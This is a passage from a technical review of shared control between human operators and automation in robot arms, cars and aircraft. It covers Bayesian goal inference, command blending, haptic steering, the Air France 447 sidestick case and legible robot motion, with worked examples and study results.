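| Right | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The robot moves forward immediately because that helps with either goal, and it turns left after the second push. A system that waited for 90% confidence would not help until the third push.

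An exact solution would have to consider how each motion affects what the system can learn later, which takes too long to compute. Hindsight optimization avoids this computation by assuming that the goal will become known immediately after the next motion, so the robot never moves just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in shared control because the operator keeps supplying inputs. Their system could update its assistance 50 times a second.

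In one study, 23 able-bodied people used a joystick to position a fork, held by a robot arm, above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six movements at a time, so participants had to keep switching modes. A system that waited for a confident prediction of the goal lacked one 69% of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. By then participants had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down, which was the same for every bite.

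Hindsight optimization helped participants from the start, and they succeeded more often and finished faster than with the threshold method or no assistance. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch modes.

Early help was less welcome in an easier task, in which ten people with robotics experience picked up objects from a table. Hindsight optimization again reduced task time and joystick movement, but participants felt less in control and tended to prefer the threshold method, although the preference was not statistically significant. One participant wrote that they disliked feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own".

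### Adding the operator's gaze

People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so their gaze can reveal a goal sooner than the joystick does. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, combine both sources in a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that carries a belief forward from one moment to the next:

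$$b_t(g)\propto P(M_t\mid g)\,P(Z_t\mid g)\,b_{t-1}(g)$$

$M_t$ is the motion at time $t$, $Z_t$ is the gaze, and $b_{t-1}$ is the previous belief. The system uses only steady looks, in which the eyes move slower than 30 degrees per second for at least 100 milliseconds, because people take in little during the rapid jumps between them. As the belief concentrates on one goal, the robot takes over more of the movement.

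In the October paper, 20 people watched a screen and used a game controller to pick items from a container, with six possible goals. The system took 2.60 seconds on average to reach 90% confidence about the goal, and each pick took 4.40 seconds. Picks took 11.22 and 24.70 seconds with two other methods, which adjusted their assistance according to the distance to objects. But participants rated the faster of these two methods about as highly as the new system for control, predictability and responsiveness. Genua and colleagues have not yet tested their system without gaze data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the eye tracker.

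Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that gaze and motion are independent once the goal is known, which is often false. For example, an operator who misremembers which item comes next will look at the wrong item and steer toward it, and the system will count that one mistake as two independent pieces of evidence.

### Goals from vision-language models

A system that relies on motion favours whatever the hand is approaching. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an operator moving a jar of pasta toward a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop is closer, but it is common sense that people rarely want to pour pasta on a laptop, so the laptop has a very low prior in Bayes' rule.

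Casper, published in June 2025, gets this kind of common sense from a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. Casper first lists plausible tasks from the camera image, each pairing a skill with an object, such as pouring into the pot. The model then receives recent images, with an arrow marking the gripper's motion, and picks the task the operator seems to be doing. Casper runs several copies of this step at once and offers help only if enough of them agree. The operator presses a key to accept or decline. If the operator accepts, the robot performs one of eight programmed skills.

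Thirteen people used Casper to steer a mobile robot through tasks such as fetching a jar of pasta and pouring it into a container. They succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% when they did all the steering themselves. With a Bayesian method based on the distance from the gripper to each object, they succeeded 45.0% of the time, even though Casper supplied the skill to use. In a separate test on recorded inputs, a Bayesian version that also used the noisily rational model of joystick inputs did about as well as the distance-based one. The noisily rational model is therefore not enough when the costs reflect only distance.

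Copies of a model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Waiting for agreement still reduced wrong predictions in Liu and colleagues' tests, mostly because the system guessed later, when the operator's movement was clearer. The operator's confirmation catches some of the remaining errors.

Casper identifies only the current step, such as picking up an apple, and not whether the person intends to put it on a plate or hand it to someone. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called VIM to describe both the current action and the "mission" it serves. VIM writes these descriptions in ordinary language, so it needs no list of goals. Its input is four moments of video and a list of completed actions. The training and test data came from 6,600 recordings of robots. AI models labelled the recordings, and people checked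 about half of them.

The researchers scored each description by its similarity in meaning to the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. VIM averaged 0.825 for actions and 0.821 for missions, while the highest scores from any other model were 0.581 and 0.564. When neither the action nor the mission description had appeared in training, VIM's scores fell to 0.726 and 0.717. A wrong description can still score well on similarity, which matters when a robot will act on it. For example, "put the apple on the plate" and "put the apple in the basket" differ in only a few words.

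VIM also depends little on the operator's movements. A version that received only images from the start of each action, before any movement, still scored 0.793 and 0.792. Most of the information evidently comes from the scene and the completed actions, which indicate what people usually do next. An operator who wants something unusual may therefore have trouble correcting the model's prediction.

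In tests with a real robot arm, the operator began a task by hand, and a second model finished it after the operator approved VIM's description of the mission. Across five tasks with five trials each, operators spent 34.6% less time steering with VIM than with GPT-4o, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. The whole task did not always take less time, because the robot moved more slowly than a skilled operator. VIM gives no calibrated measure of confidence, so the operator has to catch its mistakes.

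### Delay, tremor and adaptation

A correct inference can still arrive too late. VIM took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per prediction, and the two OpenAI models took about 2 to 3.5 seconds. Jia and colleagues found that predictions delayed by more than two seconds could lag behind the robot's current position, because many of the actions lasted only a few seconds. Casper runs its predictions in the background while the operator continues to steer, but some participants still complained about waiting. Learning from pushes has a similar problem, because the robot in Bobu and colleagues' study did not register a new push until it had finished replanning.

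When video is delayed, an operator may push left toward a cup that the hand has already passed. The system should interpret that push using the image the operator saw at the time. Otherwise, it will take the push as evidence that the operator wants an object farther left.

The system should use a lower $\beta$ for an operator with an unsteady hand. If an operator with a tremor wants the cup on the left but pushes left only 60% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.4. After six left pushes and four right ones, the system's belief that the operator wants the cup should be 0.69, but a system that assumes $\beta=1$ reaches 0.88. Genua and colleagues reduce the effect of noise by mixing in 20% of the previous belief at each update. With $\beta=1$, this would lower the belief after one left push from 0.73 to 0.68.

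Estimating $\beta$ for each person also helps, but it can't by itself distinguish a tremor from a missing goal, because both make the inputs look random. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing goal from a poor model of how the person acts. This matters for assistive robots because many of their intended users have motor impairments. Neither the feeding study nor the Casper study included such users.

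Operators also adapt to the assistance. In the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, some people let the robot do most of the task and made only small corrections, while others pushed against it. The noisily rational model in that study assumes that people act as though the robot were not helping, so a push to the right meant only to slow the robot's leftward motion counts as evidence that the tissue is the goal. Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues modelled how readily each person changes goals in response to the robot, but the computation is too demanding for continuous movement.

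The robot's own movement can also distort the belief. After one left push, the system's belief that the operator wants the cup is 0.73, and the robot may begin moving left by itself. If the system counts two steps of that motion as pushes, the belief rises to 0.95 although the operator hasn't touched the joystick again. Javdani and colleagues prevent this by using only the operator's commands as evidence. Genua and colleagues describe their motion evidence as the arm's motion in one place and as the operator's command in another, and only using the command avoids the problem.

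### Inputs that reflect a mistake

Intent inference allows for clumsy inputs, but it usually assumes that the operator understands the situation. If a pilot mistakes airport B for airport A on the screen and turns toward it, the assistant assigns a higher probability to B as the goal the longer the turn continues.

The assistant can add "wants A but has confused the airports" to its list of possible goals, but the turn alone won't distinguish this from "wants B". Suppose the assistant initially considers the confusion one-ninth as likely as "wants B". The pilot would make the same turn toward B in either case, so each second of turning multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, and the ratio stays at nine to one. To tell the two apart, the assistant needs an input that would differ between them, such as the airport named in a radio call or the runway length entered for the landing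 calculation.

The system may also identify the right goal but have its location wrong. In the feeding study, the position the camera detected for a piece of food was sometimes slightly off. Participants tried to correct the fork's position, but the assistance kept pulling it back toward the wrong spot. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the system should detect this kind of struggle and reduce its assistance.

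## How human and automatic commands are combined

A wrong guess about the operator's goal does more harm when the automation's command carries more weight. Arbitration is the rule that sets this weight, and engineers build it in two main ways. In input mixing, a computer calculates a single command from the operator's command and the automation's. In haptic shared control, the operator and a motor both apply force to one wheel or stick, and its position is the command.

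### Blending two commands

The usual formula for input mixing is a weighted average:

$$u=(1-a)\,h+a\,r$$

Here $h$ is the human command, $r$ is the automatic command and $u$ is what the machine executes. The automation's weight $a$ runs from 0 (the operator has full control) to 1 (the automation has full control). Suppose an operator aims a robot arm 20 degrees to the left of a bottle while the automation aims straight at it. With $a=0.5$, the arm is only 10 degrees off, so an imprecise push is more likely to succeed.

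Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this policy blending, where a policy is a rule that gives a command for every situation. They show that it covers many older kinds of assistance. A force field that pushes a robot away from obstacles is a blend with a constant weight, while a robot that takes over to finish a grasp has a weight that jumps from 0 to 1.

A blend of human and automatic commands can stall if the two cancel out. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the operator can end the stall by pushing in another direction, except in odd cases, such as when the automation exactly cancels every possible push.

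They argue that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction of the goal. One simple measure of confidence uses the distance $d$ to the predicted object:

$$c=\max(0,\ 1-d/D)$$

where $D$ is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If $D$ is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 at 30 centimetres and 0.75 at 10. The designer still has to decide how much weight a given confidence earns. A timid system raises $a$ gradually and never takes full control, while an aggressive one takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

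Dragan and Srinivasa tested aggressive and timid assistance on eight students, who moved their own arms to make a robot arm grasp one of two objects. The robot initially predicted the wrong object in half the tasks. Wrong predictions added 30 seconds to a task on average, and aggressive assistance took 19 seconds longer than timid assistance. But few real systems would be wrong half the time, and the researchers estimated that aggressive assistance would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. When the task was hard and the prediction was right, every student was faster with aggressive assistance.

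The students mostly preferred whichever mode was faster, though some chose timid assistance on easy tasks because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that they were no longer controlling it. When the human and automatic commands agree, the operator may be unable to tell which one the machine is following.

*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is. Other systems reduce the automation's weight as the two commands move apart, on the assumption that the operator wants something else. A system can also set the weight by risk, for example by raising $a$ as the time to a collision shrinks.

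These rules can contradict each other. If a driver steers toward a cyclist they haven't seen, the disagreement is a reason to give the driver more weight, and the risk is a reason to give the automation more. The measured disagreement and risk could be the same if the automation has mistaken a shadow for a cyclist, but in that case the driver's command should take priority.

### When the average hits the obstacle

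Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle. The driver steers 5 degrees left, the automation steers 5 degrees right, and either would clear it. With left as negative and equal weights:

$$u=0.5\times(-5)+0.5\times 5=0$$

The car goes straight ahead and hits the obstacle. Adjusting the weight does little to prevent this, because if the car has to steer at least 4 degrees to either side, every weight between 0.1 and 0.9 causes a collision. A system that shifts control smoothly from the driver to the automation passes through that whole range.

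In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman (2016) attributes the failure to averaging's assumption that the driver and the automation each have only one possible future. The automation may rate both sides almost equally, but only its top-ranked option enters the average.

The alternative is to plan for both parties jointly. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, considers every pairing of a path $h$ that the operator may intend with a path $f$ that the machine could take, and gives each pairing a probability:

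$$p(h,f)\propto p(h)\,p(f)\,e^{-(h-f)^2/2\gamma}$$

The first term is the probability that the operator intends $h$. The second is high for paths that are safe and efficient given the surroundings. The last term is higher when $h$ and $f$ agree, and $\gamma$ sets how much disagreement the system tolerates. The machine follows the $f$ in the most probable pair of $h$ and $f$.

Suppose the car's driver clearly intends to go left, and the automation rates right at 0.55, left at 0.45 and straight ahead at zero. With $\gamma=50$, the agreement term is 1 for left and 0.37 for right. Left then scores 0.45 and right scores 0.20, so the car goes left, as the driver intended.

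Trautman proves that averaging is a special case of this method, in which the automation's options form a single bell curve around the one it ranks highest. A curve centred on 5 degrees right gives some probability to going straight into the obstacle, because it has no gap there.

A simpler rule would steer to the driver's chosen side if it is clear and to the automation's if it isn't, then keep to that choice until the car has passed. Both methods depend on the automation's information. If its map wrongly shows a wall on the left, the path on that side has a probability of zero, and the driver can't raise it by steering.

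Joint planning can be an advantage. Trautman imagines a driver who looks up from a phone, panics and jerks the wheel toward oncoming traffic. The joint planner finds no safe path there, so it disregards the input. In another example, a robot is stuck in a crowd of people waiting for an elevator, and its operator hears the elevator coming and tells the robot to go straight ahead. A safeguard against unsafe commands would block this one, but a joint planner that had kept an unlikely path through the crowd among its options could follow it as people moved away. These are thought experiments, but Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues have built a joint planner for powered wheelchairs and tested it in simulation.

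Another remedy is to keep the average and correct it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter between the blended command and the joints of a robot arm. The filter limits how much of the remaining clearance the arm can use in one step. If the limit were a fifth, an arm 10 centimetres from the safety margin could move 2 centimetres closer, and an arm 1 centimetre away could move only 2 millimetres.

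Ten people used the system in virtual reality to move cubes through a cluttered space. Without the filter, blending tended to cause more collisions than unassisted control. The filter reduced them, but collisions were fewest with the filter and no blending. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the help toward the goal seems to have made the arm less safe in this task. The filter also looks only one step ahead. In the car example, a filter like this could reject the straight-ahead command but have no basis for choosing between left and right.

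### Two forces on one wheel

With input mixing, a driver who turns the wheel and sees the car go straight can't tell whether the automation opposed the turn or the steering failed. Abbink, Mulder and Boer argue in *Haptic shared control* (2011) that this makes it hard to know when and how to disagree with the automation. Mixing also changes how the vehicle responds to the controls, so it may weaken a pilot's feel for the aircraft, which matters if the automation fails.

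In haptic shared control, the position of the wheel still determines where the car goes, and the driver can feel the motor turning it. When the wheel is at rest, the torques on it balance:

$$\tau_h+\tau_a+\tau_r=0$$

These are the torques from the driver, the automation's motor and the road. Designers often make the motor act like a spring that pulls the wheel toward the automation's preferred angle $\theta_a$, so that $\tau_a=K_a(\theta_a-\theta)$. The driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring, with stiffness $K_h$ around the angle $\theta_h$ that the driver wants. Ignoring the road, the wheel settles at

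$$\theta=\frac{K_h\theta_h+K_a\theta_a}{K_h+K_a}$$

This is the same blending formula, with $a=K_a/(K_h+K_a)$, so haptic shared control can also steer a car straight into the obstacle. But the driver can feel the motor pulling the other way and immediately change the weight by tensing or relaxing. If the motor's stiffness is 1 newton-metre per degree and the wheel is stuck at zero, the driver feels a pull of 5 newton-metres to the right. The driver can bring the wheel to 5 degrees left by pushing with 10 newton-metres.

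Abbink and colleagues call the strength of the automation's pull the level of haptic authority. *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2018) equates it with the stiffness around the automation's target angle, $K_a$ in the formula. Halving $K_a$ would let the driver override the motor with 5 newton-metres of torque, but the motor would then do less to keep a distracted driver in the lane.

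Abbink and colleagues found that designers mostly chose the automation's level of authority by trial and error. The results were still often good. A system that Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie described in 2005 improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29%. The level can also vary during use. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues tested a control that let eight operators adjust the automation's authority by gripping it harder or more softly.

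### Covering for each other's faults

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) reports a University of Michigan experiment that tested whether a driver and an automated system could each catch what the other missed. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 36 kilometres per hour along a road with ten obstacles, each of which appeared about four seconds ahead. The researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and another two from the automation, and told the drivers in advance.

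The participants tried three schemes. In "Active Safety", the driver steered and the automation took over when it predicted a collision. In "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel. In the third scheme, haptic shared control, both applied torque throughout. The table shows how many obstacles they hit:

| Scheme | Visible to both | Hidden from driver | Hidden from automation | Total |
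|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |

A driver or an automated system working alone hit every obstacle hidden from it, or 20% of the total, so all three schemes were a large improvement. But sharing control also introduced a few errors. Together, drivers and automation hit nine obstacles that were visible to both, though neither hit any obstacle it could detect when working alone.

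Active Safety did badly when only the automation could detect the obstacle, because drivers saw an empty road and often held on to the wheel against the force of the motor. With Autopilot, drivers were slow to notice that the automation had missed something, and swerved more widely when they took over.

Haptic shared control had the fewest collisions, but the overall difference between the schemes was not statistically significant. Active Safety was clearly worse than the other two for obstacles hidden from the driver. Drivers also knew to expect faults, which came about every 20 seconds, often enough to keep them alert. In a real car, where the automation might miss an obstacle only once in several months, the driver would be much less ready.

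### Conflict torque

Conflict torque is the opposing force when the driver and the motor push the steering wheel in opposite directions. Vreugdenhil (2019), in *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, measured it with 26 drivers in a simulator at about 85 kilometres per hour. Obstacles appeared either 1.85 or 3.7 seconds ahead, and the motor turned the wheel to guide the car around them.

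With haptic guidance alone, the two torques opposed each other for about half the time during the late obstacles and over a third of the time during the earlier ones. Yet drivers did over a quarter less steering work than without guidance. The conflict measure counts any opposition, however slight, including when a driver lightly restrains a motor that is turning the wheel helpfully. Using the same guidance path for everyone probably added to the conflict, since drivers differ in how early and how widely they swerve.

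One way to reduce conflict is to change the automation's plan when the driver steers against it. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this, developed by researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and JTEKT, a Japanese maker of steering systems. Many driver-assistance systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel firmly enough, but this one stays on and adapts its planned path to the driver's input.

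When a driver steers outward to give a parked van more room, an ordinary lane-keeping motor pulls the car back toward the centre of the lane the whole way past. In a system that shifts the planned path outward with the driver, the motor resists less. According to Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023), the driver only needs to hold, steer and release the wheel, and can feel where the automation is heading. ETH Board's *Autonomous steering system keeps human drivers engaged* reports that the developers have also tested the system on the road. The automation still has to distinguish a request for a new path from a passing correction, and a misread push could now affect more of the journey.

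### Sharing control or taking turns

Researchers have debated whether drivers and automation should share control or trade it. Supporters of sharing, including Abbink, argue that drivers who have to catch the automation's errors should keep their hands on the wheel and feel what the automation is doing. Their most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the steering left the road.

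Supporters of traded control reply that a complete, silent failure at the worst moment is rare, and that sharing brings only modest benefits the rest of the time. In a 2017 simulator study by Timo Melman and colleagues, haptic guidance reduced the average distance from the lane centre on a narrow road from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. It also led drivers to go faster, at 113 kilometres per hour instead of 106. Weakening the guidance at high speed prevented this increase in speed.

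Drivers can also come to depend on shared control. In a 2015 experiment, Bastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues switched off haptic guidance without warning near the end of each drive. Drivers who had received continuous guidance steered worse for a short time, but those whose guidance came on only when they strayed half a metre from the lane centre did not.

The best evidence for traded control comes from emergencies. In another 2020 simulator study by Michigan researchers, the automation steered around a pedestrian. When the steering wheel stayed connected, drivers sometimes caused a collision that the automation would have avoided. When the automation disconnected the wheel first, drivers couldn't interfere, but they also couldn't stop it when the researchers made it steer into oncoming traffic.

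If automation of this kind were right in 99% of emergencies and steered into traffic in the other 1%, the study's results would imply about 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies with the wheel disconnected, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The driver's ability to resist helps little when the automation is nearly always right and there is no time to think.

The two sides mostly describe different situations. When a car can stop safely by itself or warn the driver well in advance, traded control avoids needless conflict over the wheel. When the car's limits are hard to predict, as in city traffic, a driver whose hands are already on the wheel can react sooner. In a 2022 test-track study, Petermeijer and colleagues had a car steer uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control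 corrected the steering while feeling the automation push back, and drivers preferred shared control.

None of these studies shows what happens after years of use. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that there was little long-term evidence on skills and overreliance. A driver can hold the wheel and feel the motor's small corrections while thinking about something else.

### When two pilots fly at once

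The same problem arises when two people share the controls. On Boeing airliners, a linkage joins the pilots' control columns, so when one pilot pulls back, the other sees and feels the column move. If one column jams, applying enough force to the other disconnects them.

Airbus airliners since the A320 have a separate sidestick beside each pilot. A spring returns each stick to its centre, and moving one doesn't move the other. Only one pilot is supposed to fly at a time, but if both move their sticks, the flight computers add the two inputs together, up to the most that one stick can command. Two half pulls have the effect of one full pull, and a full pull and a full push cancel out.

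When both sticks are off centre, lights flash and a voice announces "Dual input". Either pilot can take sole control by holding down a button on their stick, which disables the other stick. The voice then announces which side has priority. If both pilots press their buttons, the last to press gets control. If a pilot holds the button for 40 seconds, the other stick stays disabled after release until either pilot presses a button again.

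Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), ice crystals had probably blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right seat pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its nose was too high relative to the airflow for the wings to produce enough lift.

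With linked columns, the copilot in the left seat would have felt his column move back as the other copilot pulled on his. BEA noted that one pilot can't easily see the other's sidestick inputs, and that flying in cloud at night made it harder to monitor the aircraft's attitude. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the left-seat copilot took priority, and the other copilot took it back almost immediately without saying so. Less than a minute before impact, both were moving their sticks at the same time.

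BEA did not list the sidesticks among the causes. The crew never recognised the stall despite other signs, including a warning that sounded for almost a minute. A moving column would have given them one more clue when they were already missing several.

Separate sticks also have advantages. They save weight and space, leave a clear view of the instruments, and prevent a jam on one side from blocking the other. If one pilot collapses onto their stick, the other can take control by pressing a button rather than by force.

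Pilots can also make conflicting inputs when their control columns are linked. In April 2022, the two pilots of an Air France Boeing 777 approaching Paris pushed and pulled against each other during a go-around. BEA found that the opposing forces had desynchronized their control wheels for 12 seconds. The aircraft landed safely.

Active sidesticks are meant to combine the advantages of both designs. Motors make each stick follow the other, so the pilots can feel each other's inputs without a mechanical linkage. The motors can also move the sticks while the autopilot is flying, or make them harder to pull as the aircraft nears a stall. Gulfstream's G500 business jet, certified in 2018, was the first civil aircraft to have them. The motors and sensors add cost and new ways to fail. If the electronic link is lost, the aircraft again needs a rule for combining the inputs from two separate sticks.

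## How a system shows the operator what it has understood

An active sidestick lets each pilot feel the other's control inputs. Most assistance systems have no comparable way to show the operator which goal they have inferred, so the operator has to guess it from the machine's movements.

Suppose a person is steering a robot arm toward a tissue beside a cup. The system correctly infers the target and starts to help, but the shortest path to the tissue looks almost the same as the shortest path to the cup. The person can't tell whether it is safe to let go of the joystick, so they keep steering. If the system has inferred the cup instead, the person notices only when the arm veers off near the end, and then has to make a large correction. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both failures. In the paper's simulation, participants had to say halfway through which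 of two targets the system had inferred. When the assistance took the shortest path, they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Displaying the inferred goal

The most direct remedy is to show the goal on a screen or name it aloud. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with 25 people who steered a robot arm with a game controller. In one task, participants put bottles and condiments on shelves. In the other, they picked three items out of a cluttered group of six and dropped each into the right recycling bin.

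Every participant did both tasks without assistance, with assistance but no feedback, and with assistance and each of four kinds of feedback. The simple visual display drew a box around the object the system had inferred as the goal. The rich one boxed every candidate and added its name and a confidence score. The simple spoken version named the new goal whenever the estimate changed, while the rich one read out confidence figures, such as 60% for the bottle and 40% for the cup. All the assisted conditions used the same software to infer goals and blend commands.

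With each of the four kinds of feedback, the system inferred the right goal more of the time and switched between goals less often. Since the software was the same, the improvement must have come from how people steered. Someone who sees the box jump to the wrong bottle can correct it immediately. The four kinds of feedback did not differ significantly on either measure, so the confidence scores brought no clear benefit, though 25 participants may be too few to detect a small one.

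Preferences depended on the task. For shelving, 52% of participants liked the rich visual display best. For the cluttered sorting task, only 16% did, while 48% chose the single box. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Hardly anyone chose the rich spoken version for either task. People can glance at a number on a screen when they have time, but a spoken sentence interrupts them, and the estimate may have changed before the sentence ends.

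A screen also draws the operator's eyes away from the work. Belsare and colleagues used a separate tablet, and some participants preferred brief spoken cues because they could keep watching the arm. Text messages from controllers may also increase the time pilots spend looking down, according to the FAA.

Augmented reality can reduce this burden by drawing the information onto the operator's view of the scene. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) describes a display that marks both the inferred target and points along the planned path. Showing the path helps because a robot arm sometimes has to move away from an object to get around a joint limit, which can look as if the system has guessed the wrong target. According to The Air Current, Airbus's DragonFly demonstrator aircraft similarly used speech recognition to transcribe the controller's taxi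 instructions and overlaid them on a cockpit display of the airport. This could let the crew spot a misheard turn before reaching it.

### Motion that reveals the goal early

A machine can also show which goal it has inferred by how it moves. In 2013, Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. A straight line to the tissue is predictable but not very legible when the cup is next to it.

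*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual measure of the legibility of a path $\xi$:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(g^*\mid \xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

Here $P(g^*\mid\xi_{0\to t})$ is the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal $g^*$ after seeing the motion up to time $t$. The weight $f(t)$ is larger early on, for example $T-t$ for a movement that lasts until $T$, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early. The probability of each possible goal $g$ depends on how much of a detour the motion so far would be for someone heading there:

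$$P(g\mid\xi_{0\to t})\propto P(g)\,\frac{e^{-C(\text{path so far})-C(\text{best path from here to }g)}}{e^{-C(\text{best path from the start to }g)}}$$

where $C$ is the cost of a path, such as its length.

Suppose the tissue and the cup are equally likely goals. They are 40 centimetres ahead of the hand and 10 centimetres apart, and the hand starts in line with the midpoint between them. Assume also that each centimetre of path adds a penalty of 1. The table shows what an observer could infer once the hand has moved 10 centimetres forward. From that point, the hand goes straight to the tissue.

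| Distance moved toward the tissue's side | Probability of the tissue | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 cm (direct path) | 0.60 | None |
| 5 cm | 0.84 | 2% |
| 10 cm | 0.96 | 11% |

Most of the gain comes from a small detour.

The formula scores a complete path, but in shared control the operator can change the path at any moment. Liu and colleagues therefore score only the next movement $a$:

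$$L(a)=\log \pi(a\mid g^*)-\log \max_{g\neq g^*}\pi(a\mid g)$$

In this version, $g^*$ is the goal the system has inferred, and $\pi(a\mid g)$ is the probability that a person who wanted $g$ would make that movement. A movement has a high clarity score $L$ when it is much more likely from someone who wanted $g^*$ than from someone who wanted anything else. The robot picks the movement with the highest $\lambda L+Q$, where $Q$ rewards getting closer to the inferred goal and $\lambda$ sets the weight of clarity.

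In the simulation, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two targets with $\lambda$ at 0, 5 or 10. With the direct path ($\lambda=0$), participants answered at the halfway point that the system had understood their intention only 38% of the time. This rose to 96% with the medium setting and 99% with the high one, and participants identified the inferred target equally often. They also used the joystick much less. They found the high setting the most intuitive, but rated it no better than the medium one as a collaborator, and some thought it too assertive.

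Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced their joystick effort by 27% but increased the average task time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

The layout of the simulation favoured legible motion. The two targets were only about two degrees apart when seen from the starting point, so a direct path gave almost no clue which one it led to. If the objects were farther apart, ordinary assistance would be fairly easy to read.

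Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the system is confident about the wrong goal. Legible motion should expose the mistake sooner, but their system also gives the robot more control as its confidence rises and it gets closer to the inferred goal. The operator's command can end up with a weight of only 0.2, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

### Resistance as a signal

In haptic shared control, the driver can feel which way the motor is pulling, but not necessarily how confident the system is about the driver's goal. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, vary a robot arm's response with both direction and confidence:

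$$d=d_1\pm d_2\cos\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle between the operator's command and the system's preferred direction. When confidence is low, the sign is negative and $d$ sets the damping, a drag that increases with speed, so the arm moves more easily toward the inferred goal than away from it. When confidence passes a threshold, the sign becomes positive and $d$ sets the stiffness of a spring-like force that drives the arm toward the position given by the blended command. This force is strongest when the operator is already pushing in the preferred direction.

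With the study's values, and confidence at half the threshold, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second meets 1 newton of drag if the operator is heading for the inferred goal and 3 newtons if they are heading directly away from it. This difference grows with confidence, drops to zero at the threshold, then grows again as confidence rises further. If an operator's hesitation keeps confidence near the threshold, the arm's response could keep changing in a way that is hard to interpret.

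The drag acts on the arm rather than the controller, so a person with an ordinary gamepad sees the arm move sluggishly but feels no resistance in their hands. Chen and colleagues tested both a gamepad and a haptic device with 12 participants, nine of whom had a background in robotics. The participants picked up stationery without assistance, with ordinary blended assistance, and with blending plus the new forces. In some trials they kept one goal, and in others they switched goals once or went back and forth.

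Participants completed the task faster with the new forces than with ordinary assistance or no assistance, and their commands matched the robot's more closely. Ordinary assistance did not improve this agreement compared with no assistance, and made it worse when participants kept changing goals. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the version with the new forces.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from communication, because the forces also help move the arm and could save time even if the operator learned nothing from them. The system also uses the same kind of force to keep the arm away from positions where it can't move freely in every direction. An operator who feels resistance therefore can't tell whether the system has inferred the wrong object or the arm is in an awkward position.

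### From robot arms to cars and cockpits

The three studies measured different things, so they can't show which channel is best. All three suggest that operators work better with a system when they can tell what goal it has inferred. Two found that modest signals were enough, since neither the strongest legible motion nor the full list of confidence scores clearly improved coordination further.

But participants knew which object to reach, it was on the system's short list, and a mistake delayed them by a few seconds. A pilot may want something that is not on the list, and may be talking to a controller when the signal appears.

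Legible motion is the hardest to transfer to cars and aircraft. A car can't swing across its lane to show that it has inferred a left turn, and an airliner has to follow its clearance. Exaggerated movement can also be less predictable (*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, 2026), and other drivers rely on a car being predictable. Resistance in the steering wheel is more practical because many cars already have steering motors, but drivers also feel the road through the wheel. They would need to distinguish a signal about the inferred goal from the effect of a rut or a crosswind.

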